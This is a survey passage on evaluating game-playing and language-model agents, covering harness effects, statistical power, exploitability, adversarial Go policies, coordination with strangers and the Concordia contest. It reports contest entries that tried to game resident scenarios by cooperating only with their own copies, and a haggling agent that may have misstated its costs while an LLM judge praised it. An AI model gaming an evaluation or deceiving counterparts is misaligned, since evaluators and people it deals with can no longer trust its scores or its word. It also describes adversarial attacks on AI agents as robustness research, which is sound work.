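The harness in *LLM CHESS* lists the legal moves but leaves out the game's history, while Game Arena's gives the history but not the legal moves. *LLM CHESS* includes the list because many models would otherwise have bunched together at the bottom of the scores. Although both tests use chess, Game Arena's depends more on keeping track of the board.

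The standard control is to give every model the same retry limit, but in Game Arena the number of retries a model needed still varied with the strength of its opponent. Reporting forfeits separately helps readers see how much they contributed to a score. Dropping the forfeited games would bias the result, because it would leave only the games in which the model stayed within the retry limit.

The reasoning budget is harder to equalise. *Orak* gives some idea of what extra steps can do, because it ran GPT-4o with four harnesses. The basic one asked only for an action, and the others added reflection on past moves, planning, or both. In the courtroom game Ace Attorney, GPT-4o scored 49.9 with the basic version and 85.3 with reflection. In the strategy game StarCraft II, it won half its games with the basic version, none with reflection and all of them with both additions. The spreads reported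 for StarCraft II are consistent with four games per version, so the exact win rates mean little.

Across all twelve games, GPT-4o did best with both additions, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B did best with reflection alone. For its main ranking, *Orak* gave every model the same harness in each game, choosing the one that worked best for GPT-4o, which was also being ranked.

Game Arena runs each model on its provider's default settings, so some models may reason for much longer than others. A common token limit would fix that, but costs would still differ because token prices vary by model. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues publish the cost of each result next to its score, so readers can at least see these differences.

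### Models that change without notice

A provider can update a model without changing its name, and an evaluator may then mistake the effect of the update for that of a better prompt or a weaker opponent. In a contest, an update to one agent also changes the scores of every agent that plays it. Evaluators can control for this by using a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and by recording the versions of the harness, the game and the scorer.

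Even when the model version is pinned, other parts of the system can change. Zhu and colleagues point out in their 2026 position paper that a provider's content filter may block a request before the model sees it, and a simple scorer will record this as the model's failure. With open models, the same weights can give different outputs on different inference engines, the software that runs them. A small difference early in an episode can then change the rest of it.

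Providers also retire old versions, so a test cannot keep using the same one permanently. Zhu and colleagues recommend "bridge evaluations", which run a few of the same agents under both the old and new set-ups and compare the results. The two series of results can be linked if all the scores move by a similar amount and the agents' order stays the same. Otherwise, they should be kept separate.

### Models or whole agents

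Zhu and colleagues argue from these sources of variation that "LLM agent performance" is not a single thing that a benchmark could measure. If two agents score 62 and 58, each in a harness that its own developers have optimised, the higher-scoring agent may be built on the weaker model.

An evaluator has to settle two questions before the scores mean anything. The first is what counts as part of the contestant, which the paper calls the candidate boundary. The second is whether everything outside that boundary stays fixed or varies on purpose, which it calls the condition policy. Together they give four kinds of result:

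| | Other conditions fixed | Other conditions varied on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Contestant is the model** | Which model does better in this harness? | Does that hold with other harnesses, prompts or budgets? |
| **Contestant is the whole agent** | Which agent does better under these rules? | Does that hold in other environments or with other budgets? |

The same change can therefore belong to different columns, depending on what counts as the contestant. A new prompt tests robustness if the contestant is a model, but it creates a new contestant if the prompt is part of the agent. Zhu and colleagues compare this with motor racing, where engine tests and lap times are both valid measures, but a fast lap doesn't prove that the engine is better.

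One objection to a fixed harness is that it slows progress, because it gives no credit for better memory or planning. To address this, the paper ranks models and whole agents separately, which seems right. A harder problem is that no shared harness is neutral, as *Orak*'s choice of defaults illustrates. Zhu and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to the harness used. But readers usually want to know which model is better in general, and only the right-hand column of the table comes close to showing that.

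The paper doesn't discuss how one agent's harness can affect other agents' scores. On a fixed benchmark, a better harness raises only the score of the agent using it, but in a head-to-head ranking it also lowers the scores of the agents that lose to that agent. Mixing plain models with optimised agents in one pool can therefore change every rating.

### How many games are enough

Even with everything else controlled, luck remains. If an agent's true win rate is *p* and it plays *n* independent games without draws, the 95% interval around its observed win rate is roughly

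$$\pm\, 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an even match, getting this down to 5 percentage points takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 games. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 rating points, so 385 games may look like enough to detect one. But the observed rate will fall below 55% about half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. To detect the lead in 80% of experiments, an evaluator needs

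$$n = \left( \frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.5} \right)^2 \approx 780.$$

The number rises steeply as the agents get closer:

| True win rate | Rating lead | Games for an interval that just reaches 50% | Games for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 385 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 97 | 194 |
| 70% | 147 | 25 | 47 |

Draws that count as half a win reduce the variation, so these figures are somewhat too high for chess. Games are also often not independent, which is a more serious problem. In Game Arena's standard chess matches, the models consistently favoured the Sicilian Defence, so many games began alike. If games come in batches of *m* with a correlation of *ρ* within each batch, *n* games carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With batches of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, 780 games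 carry about as much information as 410 independent ones. For poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole 100-hand episodes instead of single hands.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads the chess ratings, 28 points ahead of second-placed Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which is equivalent to a win rate of 54%. Confirming such a small lead from direct matches would take about 1,200 games, an impractical number, and the two played 40. Results against shared opponents help, but the models' 95% intervals still overlap widely (1217 to 1428 and 1205 to 1405). Given that overlap, it is unsurprising that the two swapped places when the games started from other openings.

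*Poker Arena* (2026) compares seven models over 1,000 hands. Claude won the most chips but came fifth on the average of nine skill scores, while Grok came second on chips and first on the average. The paper concludes that the "best" model depends on how the results are combined. Chance may be a simpler explanation for some of the chip ranking. In Game Arena, GPT-5.2's winnings had a margin of error of 7 big blinds per 100 hands after 180,000 hands. After only 1,000 hands, the margin would be about 94, larger than the gap of 66 between the first and ninth of Game Arena's ten models. The formats differ, so this is only a rough guide.

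*Orak*'s fighting-game ranking, which the 8-billion-parameter Minitron-8B topped, is based on little data. Each pair of models played a single best-of-three match, with both using the same character. If one model has a 55% chance of winning each round, the weaker model still wins 42.5% of such matches. Each model played at most 21 rounds against its seven opponents, and even 21 rounds would leave a margin of error of about 21 percentage points in its win rate. If all eight models were equally good, one of them would still win all seven of its matches in one tournament out of 16.

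Minitron-8B also tied with GPT-4o in the second group in StarCraft II, although it had never beaten the game's built-in opponent and GPT-4o always had. That could mean playing against other models suits it. But each pair played only one game of StarCraft II, so each of the seven models played six. Several hundred rounds per pair would give a much clearer answer, and a confidence-based scheduler like the one Plomecka and colleagues describe could concentrate them on the pairs whose results are still uncertain.

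### Close ranks on agent leaderboards

In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) applied similar tests to public leaderboards. These use fixed tasks, not matches between agents, but people read their rankings in the same way. The largest set of results covers 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, where agents try to fix 500 real software problems from 12 code repositories.

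Huang took the top ten submissions and compared all 45 pairs. For each pair, the method has three steps:

1. Recalculate the scores so that every repository counts equally, instead of letting the largest ones dominate.
2. Resample the tasks many times to get a 95% interval for the gap.
3. Accept a winner only if the interval excludes zero and the gap is at least 2 percentage points.

Only 5 of the 45 pairs had a winner that passed these tests and did not depend on how the repositories were weighted. The result for one other pair depended on the weights, and the remaining 39 (87%) were too close or too uncertain to call. Testing so many pairs also makes it more likely that some will appear to have a winner by chance. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for this, no pair had a clear winner.

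The gaps between the top submissions are tiny. Raw scores of 79.2% and 78.8% differ by two tasks out of 500. Under equal weights, the submission that had scored 78.8% moved ahead of one that had scored 79.2%, by 78.0% to 76.8%.

However, the 87% figure depends partly on Huang's choices. Weighting repositories equally gives those with few tasks a lot of influence, which makes the scores noisier. One submission's interval ran from 69.0% to 83.3%, about twice as wide as a simple calculation gives for its raw score. The original weighting might therefore separate more pairs. Choosing the top ten also selects agents with similar scores, so the figure is weak evidence about agents whose scores are further apart.

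Using more tasks would narrow the intervals but would not remove the effect of the settings. On the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, Huang found that o4-mini's success rate ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% across four published ways of running the test. Counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised the scores of four leading agents by 17.7 to 20.4 points. Including cost could also change the winner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led when only success counted, but o4-mini overtook it once each extra dollar per task counted as a loss of about 5 percentage points.

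## Opponents built to find weaknesses

A high average win rate can hide heavy losses to one opponent. If an agent wins every game against 99 opponents and loses 97% of its games against one more, its win rate over the whole field is still about 99%. The dangerous opponent may also be missing from the pool because nobody has built it yet, so some evaluators build one on purpose.

### Best response and exploitability

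The best response to an agent is the opponent strategy that earns the most against it. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is also the strategy that leaves the agent with the least. Write *v*\* for the payoff that optimal play can guarantee, and *u*(*a*, *c*) as before for agent *a*'s expected payoff against *c*. The agent's exploitability is

$$E(a) = v^* - \min_{c} u(a, c).$$

The minimum covers every possible opponent, whereas Nash averaging looks for the hardest mix only among the agents already in the table.

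In a rock-paper-scissors pool of 80% scissors, 10% rock and 10% paper, a player that always plays rock averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, the highest possible average. But an opponent that always plays paper beats it every time, leaving it with −1. Optimal play guarantees an average of 0, so the rock player's exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the maximum. A player that chooses at random averages 0 against the pool and has an exploitability of 0.

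If one seat has an advantage, evaluators can average the agent's exploitability over both seats. The seats' values cancel out because one side's advantage is the other's disadvantage. If the best response wins *W*₁ when the agent is in the first seat and *W*₂ when it is in the second, the average exploitability is (*W*₁ + *W*₂)/2. Evaluators can therefore calculate it without knowing how to play the game perfectly, as long as they have the best response to the agent in each seat.

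### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

Finding an exact best response means working through the whole game. This is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) train an opponent instead. They freeze the agent so that it stops learning, which makes it a fixed part of the game from the opponent's side. Ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) can then find a way to beat it.

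At each of its turns, the exploiter does the following:

1. It samples hidden cards that fit what it has seen and how the frozen agent plays.
2. It searches ahead from that deal, and repeats both steps many times.
3. It chooses a move based on the search.

A neural network guides the search and learns from the moves the search favoured and the results of the games. The exploiter can consult the frozen agent's strategy, but it can't see the agent's cards.

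The exploiter's winnings are only a lower bound on the agent's weakness, since a better exploiter might win more. Timbers and colleagues tested their method on simple poker players whose weakness they could calculate exactly. It found 98.9% of the weakness of a random player but only 69% for a player that always calls. An older method designed for poker found 64.6% for the random player and 99.1% for the one that always calls. Running several kinds of exploiter and keeping the highest result therefore gives a better estimate.

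An exploiter can also fail completely. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of the chess program AlphaZero and could exploit it after 50,000 training steps, but not after 100,000 or more. They suspect that the exploiter never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. So a failed attack alone doesn't show that an agent is robust.

A strong opponent can miss weaknesses that an opponent built to exploit the agent would find. Timbers and colleagues matched a trained agent against a nearly optimal program in Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker used in research. The program won 0.72 points per game, but its strategy is designed to avoid losing, not to exploit mistakes. A best response, the strategy that wins the most against that particular agent, would have won about 2.39. By that measure, the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than random play.

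In games like chess, exploitability can fail to distinguish strong players from weak ones. A strong player with one losing line and a player that always resigns are both maximally exploitable if an opponent can beat them every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best-known attack of this kind is on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search, and researchers measure the size of the search in visits per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. The attackers could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. They played early, weak versions first, then stronger ones that searched more.

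The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

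Repeating the attack against this repaired version exposed a more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and the attacker still loses to human amateurs.

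KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker, forming a cycle with enormous gaps in skill. Wang and colleagues note that earlier researchers had expected such cycles to fade as players of real games get stronger.

A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The attacking program, without further training, won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But people have since used the attack to beat several other Go programs.

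KataGo's developers began adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. One was the developers' continuing training on such positions. Another alternated nine rounds of training an attacker with nine rounds of training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced the type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. New attackers beat all three:

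| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
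| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers trained for different lengths of time, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The results at one and ten million visits come from only 50 games each, which leaves a margin of error of 11 to 12 points. At ten million visits, one move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, so more search isn't a practical solution.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's training budget, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. But the protection didn't carry over to new attacks, even ones that looked almost the same to a human.

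Most of these attacks exploit KataGo's weakness in ring-shaped fights. In a comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, a KataGo developer says that there are vast numbers of such fights, and that an attacker gains little by searching further once it has found one that works. The exception is a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

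People had used KataGo since 2019 as a playing partner and for analysis, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. Ordinary matches had correctly shown that KataGo beats people who play normally, including the best humans, but had not revealed that a much weaker player could beat it nearly every time.

Both Go papers suggest that training against a varied population of opponents might help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this idea on other agents, which are not language models. It concludes that such training can improve robustness, but exploiters still succeeded about 94% of the time against the highest-rated agent from one population method. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another approach, which searches for game situations in which a strong agent fails. Looking for weaknesses this way takes fewer resources because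 it needs no trained exploiter.

### Two rankings of the same 43 bots

A test can score agents on both their average result and their exploitability. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) does this with 43 bots from two competitions held around 2000. Each match has 1,000 throws, and the score is wins minus losses. Bots can score well above zero by predicting their opponents' throws, but patterns in their own play may make them predictable too.

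The benchmark measures a bot's average score against the population and the most that any bot in the population wins from it. These are six of the 43:

| Bot | Average score | Rank | Largest loss to any bot | Rank (smallest loss first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| PhasenBott | 232 | 3 | 112 | 17 |
| RussRocker4 | 172 | 8 | 530 | 35 |
| MarkovBails | 111 | 21 | 18 | 5 |
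| RandBot (random) | 0 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| RockBot (always rock) | −610 | 42 | 1,000 | 43 |

RussRocker4 ranks in the top ten by average score but near the bottom on exploitability, and RandBot shows the reverse. Greenberg does well on both, so a bot can have a high average score without being highly exploitable.

The researchers also subtract the largest loss from the average to get a combined score. This score ranks RandBot 17th and RussRocker4 29th, although RussRocker4 earns far more against typical opponents. The score weights both measures equally, but an evaluator who expects few exploiters could reasonably give the average more weight.

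A bot's largest loss to another bot is again only a lower bound on how much it can lose. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight exploiters against each bot, and the best of the eight won 420 points on average, compared with 316 for the most successful bot in the population.

Lanctot and colleagues also entered the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The model predicted the opponent's next throw, and the harness played whatever would beat that prediction. The model averaged 201 points and lost at most 46 points to any bot, which would have put it fourth on the combined score.

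But the agent always used the model's most likely prediction and never randomised, so an opponent with a copy of the model and prompt could work out every throw in advance and win all 1,000. Its true exploitability was therefore 1,000, and the 43 bots found less than a twentieth of that.

### Exploiting language-model agents

Outside zero-sum games, the opponent that earns the most isn't necessarily the one that harms the agent most. A negotiator who rejects every offer can leave the other side with nothing, but usually gains nothing either. The more useful test is to train an opponent to maximise its own payoff and see how well the agent does against it.

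*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a repeated game about dividing coins to test agents against opponents built to find their weaknesses. In each round, both players privately learn how much the coins are worth to them, exchange messages and say how many they want. If they ask for more coins than there are, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

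Suppose there are ten coins, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. If both ask for everything, they get five coins each, for a total of 55 points. If the player who values them less asks for none, the total is 100. Two players who take turns giving way both do better in the long run, but a greedy player can exploit a generous partner by asking for everything each time.

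Models trained only to maximise their own points became greedy and learned to exploit the overly cooperative GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS-120B was running at low reasoning effort, so the result may not hold when it reasons for longer. Other agents were trained to cooperate only as long as their partners did. When one of these agents was frozen and a greedy opponent was trained against it, the opponent failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. A simple test for generosity would not have distinguished this agent from an exploitable one.

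An exploiter may not need to retrain the model that plays. In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the player's weights fixed and train a second model to write notes between games about how the opponent plays. The opponents were language models prompted to follow particular strategies. Over five six-round games of rock-paper-scissors, the notes raised the player's average lead from 0.43 to 3.28 rounds per game. In limit Texas hold'em, the player went from losing 1.36 chips per game to winning 2.03.

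Telling the player the opponent's true strategy raised its rock-paper-scissors lead only to 0.75, so the player needed usable advice as well as information. The poker gain fell to 1.21 chips when the opponent changed every two games, and to 1.25 when the opponent also kept notes. Cai and colleagues built exploitable habits into the opponents, so the experiment shows that agents can quickly learn to use such habits, but it doesn't measure how exploitable language models are by default.

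If an agent keeps learning, an opponent can exploit how it learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trains one language model to influence how another learns. It reports success in three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

In bargaining, even a change of prompt can expose a weakness. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests buyers against sellers that use pressure, such as begging or insults. GPT-5.4 earned almost nothing in one of these tests, even at high reasoning effort. A buyer trained to bargain did much better, and against the insulting seller it kept more than three times as much surplus as the most capable general models.

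In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that their agents' final deals depended heavily on the opening offers, even when the agents understood what the other side wanted. An opponent could try to exploit this too by opening with an extreme offer, although the researchers did not train one to do so.

None of these experiments matches the attack on KataGo, which trained an opponent at length against the strongest public Go system of its time. The leading language models may be harder to exploit than the ones in these tests, or it may be that no one has yet built an opponent that can exploit them.

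### Does the worst case matter in practice?

One objection is that real counterparts rarely spend months looking for a weakness. In the scissors-heavy pool, always playing rock earns 0.7 on average and −1 against a paper specialist. If a share *ε* of its opponents are such specialists, and the rest come from the original pool, its expected score is

$$0.7\,(1 - \varepsilon) - \varepsilon.$$

This stays above zero, the score of random play, until specialists make up about 41% of the opponents. Below that share, the most exploitable player is still the better choice on average.

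The calculation assumes that the share of exploiters is fixed, but a profitable weakness attracts more of them. Finding the ring attack took a lot of computing power, but a Go expert could then copy it from some game records. If thousands of people use the same negotiating agent, one successful trick can work against all of them. An average also assumes that later gains can make up for a large loss, which may not be true of a company's savings.

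The weight the worst case deserves depends on who the agent deals with and what they could gain by exploiting it. The worst case matters less for an agent that schedules meetings with colleagues than for one that trades with strangers. Alongside the average score, evaluators can report the largest loss they found, how much computing power the opponent used to cause it, and what access the opponent had to the agent. A buyer could then compare the cost of an attack with what an attacker would earn from it.

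## Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

An agent that cooperates well with copies of itself may fail with a stranger, because copies share habits that the stranger lacks. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a small game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, must guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10.

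Before Bob guesses, Alice can turn on a light on his side or leave it off, without losing points either way. She can also remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal but deducts 5 points. Either player can instead end the game for a small guaranteed reward, which is 1 point if Alice ends it and 0.5 if Bob does.

The light tells Bob the answer only if both players use the same code, and there are two equally good codes:

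| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice uses "on" for cat** | 10 | −10 |
| **Alice uses "on" for dog** | −10 | 10 |

If the players share a code with probability *q*, using the light earns 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10 points on average. Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5, so the light is better only if *q* is above 75%. Two strangers who each pick a code at random have a *q* of 50%, so using the light would earn them nothing on average.

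Now take three agents. A uses "on" for cat and B uses "on" for dog. C removes the wall when it plays Alice, and when it plays Bob and sees only a light, it takes the sure 0.5. A cross-play matrix shows the result of every pairing, here averaged over both ways of assigning the roles:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | −10 | 2.75 |
| **B** | −10 | 10 | 2.75 |
| **C** | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5 |

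The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and C has the lowest. But C averages 2.75 with the other agents, while A and B average about −3.6. An evaluator who ran only self-play would therefore pass over C for an agent that does worse with unfamiliar partners.

Hayler and colleagues found the same pattern in five language models from late 2025. Each model wrote programs that could play both roles, Alice and Bob. The programs averaged 9.75 points when paired with themselves and −0.51 when paired with another model's program, which is about what random codes would score. The prompt had told the models that their programs would play with other agents' programs.

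Models that chose each move themselves made similar mistakes. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the first option, the cat, while GPT-5.2 read it as a warning and guessed dog. Many of the written programs relied on alphabetical order, which isn't safe either, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" comes before "Katze" in German.

Newer models don't reliably do better than older ones. When Claude Opus 5 played Alice, it never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time at high effort, although the older GPT-5.2 had removed it in about 75% of cases.

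Self-play doesn't always inflate an agent's score. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast that chose their own moves averaged −0.75, because the copy playing Alice and the copy playing Bob often assumed different codes. Sometimes agents fail to coordinate because they are identical. Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two Waymo self-driving cars that met at a narrow passage and each tried to give way to the other.

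The researchers also added a short instruction to every agent's prompt, telling it to avoid arbitrary conventions. All 16 pairings of four models then earned exactly 5 points in each of their five games. But in a ten-round game where partners could work out a code as they played, the same instruction lowered GPT-5.2's self-play score from about 83 points to 50, the total for playing safe in all ten rounds.

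### Hanabi and Overcooked

Researchers knew about this problem before language models. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other a limited number of hints, and score up to 25 points as a team. Specialised programs reached about 24 points in two-player self-play but did much worse with unfamiliar partners, as Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*.

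In their own study of 17 language models, teams of different models reliably scored between the two models' self-play scores. A weaker partner lowered the team's score, but there was no sign of the collapse seen in Cat & Dog.

Hayler and colleagues, by contrast, tested a smaller version of Hanabi and traced most failures to conflicting assumptions. For example, one player assumed that its partner hinted only at cards worth playing, but the partner didn't follow that rule. Differences in scoring may partly explain the disagreement between the two papers. Ramesh and colleagues let a team that runs out of lives keep its points, while Hayler and colleagues give it zero and allow only one life, so a single misunderstanding lowers the score far more in their version.

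The video game Overcooked, in which cooks share a kitchen, became another common test of teamwork. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) included two kitchens modelled on it. None of the agents scored above random play in these kitchens, even with the partners they had trained with, so we can learn little from their low scores about how they would work with unfamiliar partners.

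A control condition can separate a failure to cooperate from an inability to solve the task. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) gives each of two agents a map of the same maze with half the cells hidden, and the agents must talk to find a route. A single agent also attempts the maze with both maps. If it succeeds where the pair fails, the maze wasn't too hard.

### How Melting Pot tests agents among strangers

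Melting Pot turns the idea of cross-play into a fixed test. Leibo and colleagues built it for agents trained by trial and reward, not for language models. It has 21 game worlds and about 85 test scenarios, with 2 to 16 players. The test works as follows:

1. The developers train a group of agents in one of the game worlds, for as long as they like and by any method.
2. The organisers separately train a background population to behave in particular ways. In Clean Up, where players pick berries that stop growing if nobody cleans the river, one background agent cleans only if others do.
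3. A scenario combines the game world with some of these background agents, which the tested agents have never met.
4. In a *resident* scenario, the tested agents fill most of the seats and a few strangers join them. In a *visitor* scenario, the tested agents are the minority and have to fit in with the strangers' habits.
5. The agents play without any further training, and the organisers average the rewards of the tested agents only.

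If the tested agents fill *m* seats and *Rᵢ* is the total reward of the agent in seat *i*, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in \text{tested}} \mathbb{E}[R_i].$$

Leibo and colleagues then rescale the scores within each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst agent is often one that moves at random, and the best is often an exploiter, which they trained directly on the test scenario. But a score of 1 doesn't always mean good play. In Clean Up, for example, the exploiters did poorly because they were selfish in a game that requires cooperation.

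In a third kind of scenario, every player is a copy of one tested agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like it. These scenarios exposed agents that had each learned one job and relied on others to do the rest. In a game about running chemical reactions, one group did well in self-play and with strangers, but badly when all the players were copies of a single member. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) added roles, and developers don't know during training which roles their agents will have in a scenario.

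Testing with unfamiliar partners exposed weaknesses that self-play had missed. Leibo and colleagues trained selfish agents on their own rewards and prosocial agents on the group's shared reward. In Stag Hunt, where cooperating is rewarded only if the partner also cooperates, two kinds of prosocial agent matched their selfish counterparts in self-play but scored closer to random with strangers. They had encountered only cooperators, so they had not learned to protect themselves from agents that defect.

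### High scores against easy partners

The Melting Pot score counts only what the tested agents earn, so an agent can also score highly by exploiting the background population. For example, take a donation game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, every player decides separately for each of the other three whether to give up 1 point so that the other player gets 3. The tested agent visits three background agents that always give to each other.

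| Background agents | Visitor | Visitor's points | Each background agent's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to everyone | Always gives | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Give to everyone | Never gives | 90 | 30 | 180 |
| Copy the visitor's last choice towards them | Always gives | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Copy the visitor's last choice towards them | Never gives | 9 | 39 | 126 |

The agent that never gives scores highest when its partners give to everyone, and by far the lowest when they stop giving to it after the first round. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, so a high score is evidence of cooperative skill only if the partners can refuse to be exploited, as tit-for-tat could in Axelrod's tournaments.

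The difference shows up in the background agents' own earnings. In the example, each partner's earnings fall from 60 to 30 when the visitor only takes. Leibo and colleagues suggest reporting these earnings as a second measure, because an agent that harms background agents may also harm people.

### The Concordia Contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies the Melting Pot protocol to language models. It reports on a contest that ran from September to December 2024, with 197 participants and final entries from 25 teams.

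Concordia is a program for simulating social situations in text. An agent reads a description of its surroundings and writes in ordinary language what it will try to do or say, rather than choosing from a fixed list of moves. A *game master*, which uses a language model, determines what happens as a result and sends each agent a description of what it can observe. A language-model scorer then turns the outcome into points.

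This lets agents try things that no designer thought of, but it also brings in the problems of language-model judges. In one haggling episode, an agent selling bruised apples said that it had paid two coins for each, offered them for one and a half, and then came down to one and a quarter. A language model that summarised its behaviour praised its adaptability and the "pragmatic agreement" it reached. If the agent had told the truth about what it paid, it sold at a loss. (The summaries did not count towards the contest score.)

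The contest used five kinds of situation:

| Situation | What the agents do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Each has a favourite, but all want to be together |
| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices | A better price for one is worse for another, and no deal helps nobody |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike | A strike needs enough workers, but those who keep working still earn wages |
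| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Leaders must also satisfy their own villagers |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Promises are not binding |

All entries ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the harness around it. The organisers also limited how often an agent could call the model. The contest therefore compared harnesses, and richer teams could not win by using a stronger model.

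During development, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The final evaluation used 14 new scenarios with different places, times and numbers of players, in both resident and visitor versions. The organisers kept the background agents for these scenarios secret. Most of these agents were open to cooperation, for example by giving unconditionally or cooperating only with cooperators. Some scenarios had uncooperative partners to test whether the submitted agents could protect themselves.

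In the resident scenarios, copies of the tested agent filled most of the seats, so an agent could exploit the setup by recognising its copies and cooperating only with them. At least two teams tried something like this, but their agents came 20th and 23rd of the 26 ranked.

Raw scores weren't comparable between scenarios, so Smith and colleagues ranked the agents by Elo. The top five entries then went into a final in which they met each other. The organisers' baseline, called the rational agent, also took part:

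| Agent | Elo in first phase | Place among 26 | Elo in final | Place among 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1588 | 1 | 1433 | 6 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 2 | 1538 | 2 |
| Super Agent | 1566 | 3 | 1476 | 4 |
| Cgcal | 1564 | 4 | 1561 | 1 |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 1562 | 5 | 1533 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 16 | 1459 | 5 |

Megamind ranked first in the first phase and last in the final. Its first-phase lead over fifth place was only 26 points, which means an expected win rate of 54%. But it fell from 111 points above the baseline to 26 points below it. Three voting-based rankings of the final put Megamind fourth, so its decline is more certain than its last place. All three rankings agreed on the top three.

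Megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter each agent it met. Cgcal, the winner, looked for common ground between the other agents while taking its own expected profit into account. One final among six agents can't establish that looking for common ground works better with strong partners.

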